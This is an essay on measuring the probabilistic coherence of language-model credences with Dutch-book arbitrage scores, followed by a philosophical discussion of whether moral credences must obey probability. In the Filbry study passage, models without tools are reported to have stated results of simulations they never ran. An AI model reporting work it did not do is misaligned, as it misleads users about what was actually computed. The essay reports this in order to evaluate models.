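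The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that credences in a finite set of claims are coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against them. The easy direction is that coherent credences allow no Dutch book. If the credences come from a probability distribution, every bet priced at them has an average profit of zero under that distribution, so no combination of bets can make a profit in every outcome.

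For the other direction, we can treat the credences as a point in space, with one axis for each claim. The coherent points form a solid with flat faces, and its corners represent the possible outcomes. If the model's point lies outside the solid, a flat surface can separate the two, and the tilt of that surface gives the stakes of a Dutch book.

### The largest guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turned the theorem into a score. They asked models about a stock's return on the next trading day, divided by the standard deviation of its recent returns. One set of answers included these three:

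| Claim | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| The return is at least −1 and below 0 | 0.4000 |
| The return is at least 0 and below 1 | 0.3833 |
| The return is at least −1 and below 1 | 0.8167 |

The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so the last number should have been 0.7833. A trader can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sell a third of a ticket on the wide range. The sale brings in 0.0111 more than the purchases cost. If the return falls in either narrow range, the trader collects a third of a unit on one ticket and owes the same amount on the one sold. If it falls anywhere else, none of the tickets pays, so in every case the trader keeps about 0.011 per unit staked.

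With many claims, a computer can find the best set of bets by solving a linear program, which is a problem of making one quantity as large as possible within fixed limits, where everything varies in straight lines. Let p_i be the model's probability for claim i, and list the outcomes j that the claims can tell apart. M_ij is 1 if claim i is true in outcome j and 0 if it is false. The stake on claim i is b_i, which is negative when the trader sells. The score is

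max over b of [ min over j of Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i) ], with Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1

The trader chooses the stakes that maximize the profit in the worst outcome. The stakes can total at most 1, because without a limit the trader could keep doubling the profit by doubling every bet.

Andrews and Sarkar show that this profit equals the smallest distance *d* for which the credences can be made coherent by moving each one by at most *d*. In the example, raising the two narrow ranges by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by the same amount gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which fit together apart from rounding. No coherent set is closer by this measure, so whatever the right probabilities are, at least one of the model's credences is off by at least 0.011. For a claim and its negation, the score is half the difference between the sum of their credences and 1.

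### Ten checks and a different score

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested ten relations separately in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They built some questions from prediction websites and others from news articles. The table gives each relation, with c for the model's credence, and the failure rate of o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

| Check | Required pattern | Failures, website questions | Failures, news questions |
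|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | c(P) + c(not P) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | c(P) = c(Q), if P and Q are equivalent | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | c(P) ≤ c(Q), if P entails Q | 27% | 18% |
| AndOr | c(P) + c(Q) = c(P and Q) + c(P or Q) | 65% | 57% |
| And | c(P and Q) is at least c(P) + c(Q) − 1 and no higher than c(P) or c(Q) | 24% | 23% |
| Or | c(P or Q) is at least as high as c(P) and c(Q) and at most their sum | 48% | 48% |
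| But | c(P or Q) = c(P) + c(Q but not P) | 60% | 63% |
| Cond | c(P) × c(Q given P) = c(P and Q) | 41% | 66% |
| CondCond | c(P) × c(Q given P) × c(R given P and Q) = c(P, Q and R) | 30% | 54% |
| ExpEvidence | c(P) = c(P given Q) × c(Q) + c(P given not Q) × c(not Q) | 47% | 45% |

To decide what counts as a failure, Paleka and colleagues also used a trader's guaranteed profit, but they didn't limit the stakes. Instead, their trader faces a market whose prices move with each trade, so that further profit becomes harder to make. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p₀ to p₁ gains log p₁ − log p₀ if the claim is true, and log(1 − p₁) − log(1 − p₀) if it is false. The arbitrage score is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. For a credence of *p* in a claim and *q* in its negation, it is

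−2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) show how the arbitrage score differs from a simple gap. Each pair's sum is 0.1 away from 1, so the linear program gives both a score of 0.05, but their arbitrage scores are about 0.010 and 0.057. In the first pair, the model's two answers imply a 50% and a 60% chance that the claim is false. In the second, they imply 11% and 1%, an elevenfold difference.

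Paleka and colleagues counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is roughly the score for the pair (0.5, 0.6). By this standard, a model fails the paraphrase check if it gives 1% to one wording and 5% to another, but passes if it gives 50% and 59%. The standard is sensible for rare disasters, where the difference between 1% and 5% matters a great deal. It is less obviously right for moral questions, where few people could say how a credence of 1% differs from one of 5%.

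The failure rates also suggest that o1-mini had problems besides logic. It failed the paraphrase check about as often as the negation check, although paraphrases require no reasoning about "not". A noise floor would show how many of these failures were due to chance.

### Selected checks and a complete test

A model can pass every check on a list and still be incoherent. Suppose that exactly one of three candidates will get a job and the model gives each of them a 40% chance. Any two of these credences add up to 80%, so a tester who looks only at pairs finds nothing wrong. But all three add up to 120%, so a trader can make a guaranteed profit by selling the model a ticket on each candidate for 40 cents, since only one ticket will pay out $1.

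Andrews argues for using de Finetti's theorem directly because, under the theorem, answers are coherent exactly when no set of bets against them guarantees a profit. If a linear program finds no such bets, no further test of the same answers could show that they are incoherent. This doesn't cover questions the tester never asked, and adding claims can only raise the score or leave it unchanged.

A complete test also needs much more computation as the number of claims grows. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no claims have more than a billion possible combinations of answers, and the linear program needs an entry for each. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) points out that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set of claims. Checking all groups of two or three claims remains manageable. A tester can therefore run the complete test on small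 sets of closely related questions and use selected checks across larger ones.

### The first results

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues ran three probability tests on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They used 175 pairs of a question and its negation, 104 questions with three paraphrases each, and 51 sets of questions about two events, A and B. The last test used Bayes' rule, which requires c(A given B) × c(B) to equal c(B given A) × c(A). The table shows how often each model had a strong violation, defined as a score above 0.2.

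| Test | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 seems to have improved much less on Bayes' rule than on negation. The researchers took this as a sign that complex checks will keep finding errors in better models, but the two scores aren't comparable. The negation score is the gap between the total and 1, whereas the Bayes score is the square root of the gap between the two products. A violation of Bayes' rule counts as strong when the gap exceeds 0.04, while the negation test allows a gap of 0.2.

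The researchers asked the same question four times and found that random variation explained less than 20% of the strong paraphrase violations. They also tried to reduce inconsistency with instructions. Telling GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together cut its negation failures to 2.9%, but its paraphrase failures rose to 17.3% and its failures on Bayes' rule to 68.6%. The Bayes' rule increase was a difference of only five sets of questions.

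Paleka and colleagues tried a more direct repair, with similar results. They asked GPT-4o mini a question along with logically related ones, then replaced its forecast for the original question with the nearest one that fitted the others, as measured by the arbitrage score. This made the forecasts more consistent on the logical relation used in the repair, but not reliably on other relations.

Even the inconsistency being repaired can partly remain. If a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase, averaging each forecast with the forecast for its paraphrase gives about 0.55 and 0.65, which still differ. Training on real outcomes may work better. Andrews cites 2025 work by Chandak and colleagues in which a model trained to forecast events also became more consistent on these checks, although it wasn't trained for consistency.

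### Fifteen models and the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar's study is much larger, with 365,100 answers from 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For each of 100 stock-date pairs, a model saw the stock's last 60 daily returns and gave probabilities for 14 claims about the next day, one for each combination of four ranges except none and all. The model judged each claim in a separate conversation.

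The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The highest average was nearly 100 times the lowest, while the models' accuracy varied far less. Under the distance interpretation, a typical set of answers from the Mistral model contained at least one probability that was about 20 percentage points off. GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence was small but too large to be explained by rounding, which could produce a profit of at most 0.00005 because the models gave four decimal places.

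Using GPT-OSS-120B, the researchers found that one thing that made incoherence worse was logical links between claims. When they asked about two stocks together, adding joint questions, such as whether both would fall sharply, raised the profit by 0.0024. More questions give a trader more opportunities, so they also compared sets of equal size, each with four claims about one stock and four about both. In the "linked" sets, the four joint claims covered every way in which one particular claim about the first stock could come true, so their probabilities had to add up to that claim's probability. In the "dispersed" sets, the joint claims belonged to four different claims, so no such sum applied. The profit was 0.001 higher for the linked sets, and 0.002 higher in a similar comparison across two days.

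Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, in some cases increasing incoherence by an order of magnitude. The researchers added a note from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a mention that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven notes raised the profit significantly. Two of the largest increases came from notes expressing optimism and a gut feeling that "the probability is around 70%", respectively.

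The gut-feeling note is slightly relevant, since a guess can be evidence. But the same note accompanied all 14 questions. A person can't reasonably assign a 70% chance both to the return falling within a range and to it falling outside that range, so a model that moved toward 70% each time was bound to give incoherent probabilities. The coffee and battery details are cleaner tests because they provide no evidence about the stock.

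Useful information could also make the credences less consistent. Naming the company raised the profit, and adding a news headline raised it more. Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range lowered it, but telling the model to count those returns and then apply judgment raised it considerably. Averaging five answers to each question lowered the profit only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs.

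The same method worked for questions that nobody can check yet. The researchers asked about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, assuming that it was still listed. The average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the figure for next-day questions. The questions about later years were also longer and more complicated, so the distance in time may not explain the higher profit.

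### One conversation or many

When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in a single request, its incoherence nearly vanished. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar contrast in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, using 30 sets of questions about future events, ten for each of three rules. When the questions in a set were asked in separate conversations, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When they were asked in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single set for Gemma 4 31B.

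Filbry and colleagues conclude that these models can apply the elementary rules but have no lasting set of beliefs that they bring to every conversation. Testing across separate conversations is still fair, because people who ask related questions on different days get answers from a model that can't see its earlier answers. A count of Dutch books doesn't measure their size, so some of those found across conversations may have been tiny.

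A coherent model should also change its credences by the right amount when it learns something. In the same study, models played a version of Twenty Questions in which they had to identify an animal from yes-or-no answers. The researchers used Bayes' rule and the model's own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal to calculate what its credences should have become, so they needed no outside answer key.

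Models without reasoning soon drifted far from their own implied credences. With reasoning, they did much better, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. In a harder task about fictional proteins, where no simple formula gave the right update, models without tools sometimes reported the results of simulations they had never run. With a Python environment, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct credences.

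Dragonevskiy found that the form of a question can matter as much as the logic. Four small open models judged simple claims in two formats, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. The typical guaranteed profit was close to zero within one format, but the average between formats was 0.15 for the smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, and 0.06 for the 7B version. The 7B model's credences differed by more than 50 percentage points between formats for 13% of claims. Most of its incoherence came from comparing the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers, while its answers about capital cities were almost perfectly coherent.

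### Coherent credences that carry no information

Some of the lowest inconsistency scores come from models that have stopped expressing uncertainty. Dragonevskiy's 7B model gave almost every claim a credence near 0 or 1. A model that gives every claim a credence of 0 or 1 easily passes many checks, since 1 × 1 = 1, whether or not those credences are justified.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) also found that claims of near certainty can hide inconsistencies. The study used two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Giving a model the director's name makes the question easier, so its confidence should not fall. When asked how confident it was, a Qwen model nearly always claimed to be almost certain, and its stated confidence fell on only 4.9% of questions. The researchers then asked each question 16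 times and measured confidence as the share of answers that agreed. By this measure, confidence fell on 31% of questions.

The 31% may overstate the model's incoherence. One different answer in 16 changes the measured confidence by six percentage points, and the share of matching answers may not be a credence. But the contrast shows that a low violation rate is weak evidence of coherence if nearly all the credences are close to 1.

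A model can also pass seven of the ten checks of Paleka and colleagues by answering 50% to every question. Such a model fails only But, Cond and CondCond, which would require 0.5 to equal 1, 0.25 and 0.125 respectively. Dragonevskiy saw two of four training runs go wrong when a small model was penalized for the profit that a trader could make from its credences. Some credences settled at 0.5, while others became extreme and agreed with one another but not with the facts. Adding a penalty for inaccurate credences on questions with known answers prevented this in eight of ten further runs. Moral questions have no known answers to use this way, so a tester should at least report, alongside the coherence score, how widely a model's credences vary.

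### Credences about right and wrong

People can be unsure about morality as well as about facts. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord discuss how to act in that situation in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). One proposal that they consider is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. If c(T) is someone's credence in moral theory T, and W_T(a) is how choiceworthy act *a* is according to T, the expected choiceworthiness of the act is

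Σ_T c(T) × W_T(a)

This calculation treats credences in moral theories like any other probabilities. *Accounting for Context* (2026), which adjusts such credences to an artificial agent's situation, requires them to add up to 1, so lowering the credence in one theory may mean raising it in another. A tester can apply that rule only if exactly one theory on the list must be true. A model with credences of 0.5 in utilitarianism and 0.3 in Kant's ethics is coherent if it leaves 0.2 for the possibility that neither is true.

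Probability tests can apply to particular cases too. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.2 that a doctor's duty of confidentiality is absolute. If the duty is absolute, the doctor may not warn the threatened colleague. Assuming the duty isn't absolute, the model has a credence of 0.9 that the doctor may give the warning. By the ExpEvidence rule, its overall credence that the warning is permissible must be 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The tester can ask for each number separately and compare them, without deciding whether the duty is absolute.

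It isn't obvious that moral credences must obey the rules of probability. Nobody will ever announce whether the warning was permissible, so a bet on it could never be settled the way a bet on tomorrow's weather can. A trader could sell the model tickets on "permissible" and "wrong" for $1.20 in total and keep all the money, but only because neither ticket would ever pay out. A person might also refuse on principle to bet on moral questions.

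A common reply is that the bets only illustrate a fault that exists without them. Nobody placed bets in Andrews and Sarkar's tests, and the linear program needed only the credences and the logical relations between the claims. On this interpretation, someone who would pay $1.20 for two tickets that together must be worth $1 has valued the same thing in two incompatible ways. Critics can answer that this assumes what the Dutch book was meant to prove, namely that the value of the two tickets together must equal the sum of their separate values.

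### An argument from accuracy

Another argument is based on how close credences are to the truth rather than on betting. A true claim counts as 1 and a false claim as 0, and a credence's error is its squared distance from that number, as in the Brier score. For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a smaller total error in every possible outcome. Dragonevskiy uses a version of this result, which extends earlier work by Predd and colleagues.

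Suppose a model's credence is 0.7 that the doctor's warning is permissible and 0.5 that it is wrong. The nearest coherent credences are 0.6 and 0.4.

| Truth | Error of 0.7 and 0.5 | Error of 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The warning is permissible | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 |
| The warning is wrong | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

The coherent credences are more accurate either way, so the model has a reason to prefer them even if nobody ever learns the answer. But that reason depends on how one measures error. With plain distances instead of squares, both sets would total 0.8 if the warning is permissible and 1.2 if it is wrong, so the coherent set would have no advantage. Defenders of the argument must therefore also show that squared distance, or a measure that behaves like it, is the right one.

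The argument also assumes that moral claims describe facts, which expressivists deny. They therefore need another account of moral credence. Michael Smith argued that they can't give one, because moral judgments vary both in how confident a person is and in how wrong they think the act is. A person can be almost sure that an act is slightly wrong, or only slightly inclined to think that it is terribly wrong. If a judgment is just a desire-like attitude with a certain strength, that strength can represent confidence or seriousness, but not both.

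Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, replies that some versions of the view can represent both. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, explains moral uncertainty by the degree to which someone plans to adopt attitudes such as blame. Expressivists who take either approach must still explain why these degrees should add up as probabilities do. Degrees of disapproval in general need not, since someone can strongly disapprove of both a war and the surrender that would end it.

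Coherence also matters for a practical reason that doesn't depend on this debate. Suppose a program sends the doctor's warning only if the chance that doing so is wrong is below 40%. With the credences in the table, it would send the warning if it calculated that chance from the model's answer about "permissible" (which gives 30%), but not if it used the answer about "wrong" (50%). The decision would depend on which question the programmer asked.

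### If moral truths could not have been otherwise

The rules of probability spread credence over possible outcomes, which creates a further problem for basic moral principles. Many philosophers think these principles are necessary if true. If it is wrong to torture someone for fun, it is wrong in every possible situation, just as 17 is always prime. Ordinary moral claims can still be uncertain because they depend on uncertain facts, such as whether a patient will really attack someone. But if only possible situations count as outcomes, a basic principle is true in either all of them or none, so the rules require a credence of 1 or 0 in it.

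Coherence would then require a credence of 1 in every true basic principle and 0 in every false one. A model with a credence of 0.9 in a true principle would be open to a Dutch book, because a trader could buy a ticket on it for 90 cents and be certain to collect $1. Running this test would require knowing which principles are true.

One solution is for the tester to count every combination of answers that fits the relations already established, even if some of those combinations are impossible for reasons nobody has yet discovered. The credences for "permissible" and "wrong" must still add up to 1, but neither has to be 0 or 1. A proposal by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would support this approach. He suggests that the truth of a moral claim is relative to a context that includes a moral ordering, and that people can be uncertain about that ordering as well as about ordinary facts.

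The same difficulty arises in mathematics, where it has a more developed answer. The digit of π in the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal place could not have been different, yet a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7 seems reasonable for anyone who can't calculate it. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues describe a way to assign such credences. They treat them as prices in an imagined market in mathematical claims, which runs day after day while a separate process proves more and more theorems. The prices meet their standard if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited loss.

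The standard is weaker than de Finetti's, which rules out any guaranteed profit from the start. A trader who already knew a distant digit of π could profit from the price of 0.1, but that doesn't make the price unreasonable when there has not been time to calculate the digit. The method learns to recognize patterns among mathematical claims before it can prove those claims. Its credences become coherent in the limit, but they may still be incoherent on any particular day.

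Logical induction shows that uncertainty about necessary truths can follow strict rules. It doesn't transfer directly to ethics, because its market needs a steady supply of proofs to settle claims, and moral philosophy has no equivalent for its basic principles. A tester can borrow a more modest idea and judge credences by the relations that someone has already worked out. By that standard, a model fails if it has credences of 0.7 in "the warning is permissible" and 0.5 in "the warning is wrong", because the two claims can't both be true and the credences add up to more than 1. But a credence of 0.7 in a basic moral principle isn't a failure just because the principle, if true, would be necessarily true.

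## When relations fail for moral and philosophical questions

Each kind of consistency test has its own weaknesses, such as the unstated exceptions that can invalidate an entailment test. But some philosophical positions, if correct, would undermine several kinds of test at once, because a model could break a relation without giving a wrong answer.

### Duties that conflict

Suppose a model says that the doctor must keep the patient's secret and, in a separate conversation, that the doctor must warn the colleague. The doctor can't do both, but some philosophers would accept both answers because they believe in genuine moral dilemmas. In such a dilemma, a person has two duties and can fulfill either but not both, and neither duty overrides the other.

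The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* discusses two famous examples. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who felt bound both to stay with his lonely mother and to leave to fight the Germans. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard orders Sophie to choose which of her two children will die, and tells her both will die if she refuses. Ranking moral principles can't help Sophie, because the same principle supports saving each child.

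In symbols, a person in a dilemma has the duties O(A) and O(B) but can't do both A and B. This isn't yet a contradiction, because the contradictory of O(A) is ¬O(A), which nobody has asserted. The encyclopedia gives two arguments in which further principles lead to a contradiction.

In the first, if someone has a duty to do one thing, and doing it unavoidably brings about another, they have a duty to bring about the other too. Warning the colleague means not keeping the secret, so a doctor who has a duty to warn also has a duty not to keep the secret. But the doctor also has a duty to keep it, which conflicts with the usual rule that nobody has a duty both to do something and to refrain from it.

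The second argument relies on two other principles. One is agglomeration, which means that someone who must do each of two things must do both. The other is that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The doctor therefore has a duty to do both under the first principle but no such duty under the second.

Bernard Williams gave up agglomeration in *Ethical Consistency* (1965), arguing that people aware of such a conflict think that they ought to do each thing, not that they ought to do both. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (2011), Beirlaen objects that this gives up too much. Suppose the law requires Smith to fight in the army or do another form of national service, and Smith, a pacifist, ought not to fight. We naturally conclude that Smith ought to do the other service, but in standard deontic logic that conclusion depends on agglomeration. Beirlaen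 would combine two duties only when the person can carry out both. Giving up agglomeration also doesn't answer the first argument, whose principles are harder to deny, according to the encyclopedia.

Williams also appealed to what people feel afterwards. Sartre's student would feel guilty after either choice, and if guilt is appropriate only after wrongdoing, both choices were wrong. Opponents reply that the appropriate feeling may be regret. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anesthetic will regret the pain but has done nothing wrong. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) adds that someone who rightly breaks a promise may still owe an apology. Opponents can also say that Sophie's only duty is to save one child or the other, just as a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers does no wrong by saving either.

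Ruth Barcan Marcus defended dilemmas differently in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980). She called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. Her example was a card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The rules conflict when a red ace meets a black two, but the cards may fall so that this never happens. Similarly, "keep every patient's secret" and "warn everyone in danger" are consistent, because in some possible worlds no patient threatens anyone. By contrast, Williams's example of someone who thinks that one ought to avoid all blood sports and ought to go foxhunting is inconsistent, because no possible world allows both.

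Marcus's standard is easy to meet. As the encyclopedia points out, the existence of a possible world where clients never lie doesn't help a defense lawyer who must both protect a client's confidences and report the client's perjury. Marcus adds a second-order principle, which Greenspan (1983) describes as a direction to avoid situations of conflict. Our doctor could follow it by telling every new patient that confidentiality doesn't cover threats of violence.

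A tester who wants to stay neutral should therefore not count it as a violation when a model answers both "must keep the secret" and "must warn". Two tests remain sound even for people who believe in dilemmas. In the first, the tester asks about duties that a person can carry out together, such as promises to meet one friend at seven and another at ten. In the second, the tester asks which duty is weightier. Someone who believes that the doctor faces a dilemma will answer "neither" every time, so a belief in dilemmas can't explain why a model answers "the warning" in one conversation and "the secret" in the next.

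### If no moral claim is true

J. L. Mackie defended an error theory of morality in *Ethics* (1977). On this view, people who make moral claims are trying to describe objective requirements, but no such requirements exist, so every positive moral claim is false. "Warning the colleague is wrong" and "the doctor must warn the colleague" would both be false.

Error theorists can read "permissible" in two ways. If it means only "not wrong", they have to accept that both the warning and torture are permissible. Many avoid this by treating permission as a moral status too, so that calling an act permissible and calling it wrong are contrary claims, both of them false. A negation test on "wrong" and "not wrong" is then still valid, but a test on "permissible" and "wrong" assumes that error theory is mistaken.

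Credences in "permissible" and "wrong" may also add up to less than 1. A model could coherently have credences of 0.7 that the warning is permissible, 0.2 that it is wrong, and 0.1 that no positive moral claim is true. The tester can ask for the third credence as well, or begin every question with "Assume that some moral claims are true." Error theory causes little trouble for the other families, because an error theorist gives the same answer when a tester rewords a case, swaps its details or raises its stakes, and never accepts the general principle that an entailment test needs.

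Critics of error theory reply that we are more certain that torturing someone for fun is wrong than we are of any premise in Mackie's argument. Defenders answer that evolution and upbringing would make us feel certain whether or not the claim was true. Whoever is right, error theory can justify rejecting both verdicts on the doctor only if the model also rejects the claim that torture is wrong, and very few models do.

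### If moral claims express attitudes

Expressivists hold that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude such as disapproval. They can explain some moral inconsistencies by analogy with intentions. Intending to leave and intending to stay are inconsistent because they are the same attitude towards two incompatible things. In the same way, disapproving of giving a warning is inconsistent with disapproving of staying silent, if those are the only options.

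Nicholas Unwin pointed out that this explanation doesn't cover the simplest case. Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, traces the problem to a missing place for the word "not". "Jon thinks that murdering is wrong" has three places for it, but "Jon disapproves of murdering" has only two. Expressivists therefore have no obvious attitude to attribute to Jon if he thinks that murdering is not wrong.

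Schroeder shows that the missing attitude can't be disapproval of something else. The doctor may be free either to warn or to stay silent, so "warning is not wrong" and "silence is not wrong" are consistent. But if each sentence expressed disapproval of something incompatible with the act it mentions, those two things would be incompatible with each other, and the sentences would be inconsistent. Expressivists therefore usually add a second attitude, tolerance. Schroeder objects that they assume tolerating an act is inconsistent with disapproving of it, which is what they had to explain.

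His own solution splits disapproval into a general attitude, "being for", and its object. To think that murder is wrong is to be for blaming people for it, and to think that murder is not wrong is to be for not blaming them. The two thoughts are again the same attitude towards incompatible things. Other philosophers deny that this is the only solution. *Moral expressivism and sentential negation* defends two alternatives, and *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem for Expressivism* (2014) argues that the problem arises only for the examples that expressivists usually choose.

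All of them agree that "wrong" and "not wrong" are inconsistent, so the negation test survives. What a violation proves may change, however. If there are no moral facts, a violation doesn't show that an answer is false, only that the model has expressed attitudes that nobody can coherently combine. The minimum error rate then becomes the minimum share of answers that must change, whether or not any of them is false. (Some expressivists do call moral claims true or false, but mean by "true" little more than that they agree.)

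Expressivists have more to explain about entailment tests, which combine a moral principle with facts about a case. Schroeder says his solution works for purely moral language but doesn't show how to handle language that mixes moral and factual claims. Still, hardly anyone concludes that arguments combining the two are invalid. If expressivists couldn't explain why a valid argument is valid, that would be a reason to doubt expressivism.

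### Shifting standards and borderline cases

Relativists such as Gilbert Harman hold that an act is right or wrong only relative to a moral framework, much as an object moves only relative to a frame of reference. A model might judge the doctor by professional ethics in one conversation and by the ethics of friendship in another. "The doctor is allowed to warn" and "the doctor is not allowed to warn" could then both be true.

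All the relations hold if the standard stays fixed, so a tester can name the same standard in every prompt, for instance "by the usual standards of medical ethics". But the model then only has to report what those standards require, so the test no longer measures its own judgment. Often the tester doesn't need to name a standard. Replacing "doctor" with "physician" gives a model no reason to apply a different standard, so relativism doesn't justify a verdict that changes with the synonym. Moving the story from Oslo to Lima is riskier, because a relativist may think that different standards apply there.

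Critics object that relativism makes real disagreements disappear. If I call the warning wrong by my standard and you call it permissible by yours, we may both be right. Relativists can answer that we still disagree about what to do.

Even with a fixed standard, a question may have no true answer. "Serious violence" has no sharp boundary, so it may be indeterminate whether a doctor is permitted to break confidentiality to prevent a slap. Timothy Williamson holds that vague words do have sharp boundaries, although we can't know where they lie. On that view, exactly one of "permissible" and "wrong" is true, so the negation test is sound.

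Supervaluationists count a claim as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. If some acceptable definitions of "serious violence" include a slap and others don't, then on this view neither "a slap is serious violence" nor its negation is true. A model that accepts neither is therefore right, but it fails a test that requires it to accept one of them.

On both views, accepting both verdicts is an error. Ordering tests also still work if the tester places "indeterminate" between "wrong" and "permissible". Probability tests are less secure, because Hartry Field has argued that someone who is sure a claim is indeterminate should have low credence in both the claim and its negation. A tester can offer "there is no fact of the matter" as an answer separate from "I don't know", and can check that a model giving this answer for a claim also gives it for the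 negation, since a claim is indeterminate only if its negation is too.

### A hundred reasonable answers

The preface paradox raises a problem that doesn't depend on the status of morality. In *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965), David Makinson imagined an author who has good reason to believe every statement in a new book. The author has also found mistakes in every earlier book, and so says in the preface that this one must contain some too. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, but they can't all be true, because if every statement in the book is correct, the preface is wrong.

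Suppose a model accepts 100 independent claims and has a credence of 0.99 in each. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the model should have a credence of about 0.63 that at least one is false. With 69 claims, the probability that all are true is already slightly below one half. The author's position resembles that of Williams's agent, who accepts each of two duties but not the duty to do both.

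One response is that the author should believe only that each statement is very probable, rather than believe any of them outright. This removes the inconsistency, because credences of 0.99 in each statement and 0.63 in a mistake somewhere are coherent. But it would leave people with few outright beliefs about anything complicated.

The paradox excuses only large conflicts. If *n* claims cannot all be true, at least one is false in every possible outcome, so coherent credences in them must satisfy

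average credence ≤ 1 − 1/*n*

In the preface paradox, someone reasonably believes each of many claims while also believing that at least one is false. This is reasonable only up to a limit. If n claims can't all be true, a model with coherent credences can't have a credence above (n − 1)/n in every one of them. The limit is 1/2 for two claims, 2/3 for three, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. If a model accepts only claims in which its credence is above 0.9, a conflict among ten or fewer of them can't be explained by the preface paradox. A conflict among three confident answers is much stronger evidence of poor judgment than one that needs a hundred, so a tester who finds an inconsistency in a long list of answers should look for the smallest group that conflicts.

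### Three claims about free will

Philosophers often present a problem as a small set of attractive claims that cannot all be true. One such set concerns free will:

1. The past and the laws of nature fix everything that people do.
2. If the past and the laws of nature fix everything that people do, nobody can act freely.
3. People sometimes act freely.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. The main positions differ over which one to reject.

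| Position | Claim it rejects | Usual reason |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarianism (unrelated to the political view) | The first | Some choices are not settled until people make them |
| Compatibilism | The second | People act freely when they act on their own reasons without coercion |
| Hard determinism | The third | The feeling of freedom is an illusion |

A tester can ask a model about each of three claims that cannot all be true, using a separate conversation for each, without deciding which position is correct. Accepting all three is a violation. Coherent credences in these claims add up to at most 2. If the model gives credences of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, which add up to 2.3, at least one of them must be too high by at least 0.1.

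The word "freely" has to keep the same meaning throughout. If it means "without coercion" in the third question and "in a way that nothing earlier settled" in the second, a model can accept all three claims without error. But using either definition throughout would settle the dispute, because the second claim is false if "freely" means "without coercion" and true under the other definition. A more neutral wording is "freely, in the sense that moral responsibility requires".

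People seem to make this mistake too. In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007), Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens. Most people said nobody there could be fully responsible for their actions. But most of those who read about a man in that universe killing his wife and children said he was fully responsible.

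### Conditions that no theory can meet

Some conflicts between attractive claims are much harder to see. Population ethics is about which of two possible populations is better when they may differ in size. Arrhenius (2011) proves in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* that no transitive ranking of populations can meet all five of the following conditions, simplified here.

| Condition | Rough meaning |
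|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | Raising enough people from lives barely worth living to excellent lives is at least as good as a slight gain for one person |
| Non-Elitism | A slight loss for one person is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level |
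| Weak Non-Sadism | For some number of bad lives, adding any number of good lives instead is at least as good |
| Weak Quality Addition | Adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives and any number of lives barely worth living |

Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their total welfare, breaks the last condition. Suppose we can add either a million people with a welfare of 100 each, or a million people at −100 together with 300 million people at 1. The first group's total is 100 million and the second's is 200 million, so a total utilitarian prefers the second. Enough people at 1 would outweigh any number of excellent lives.

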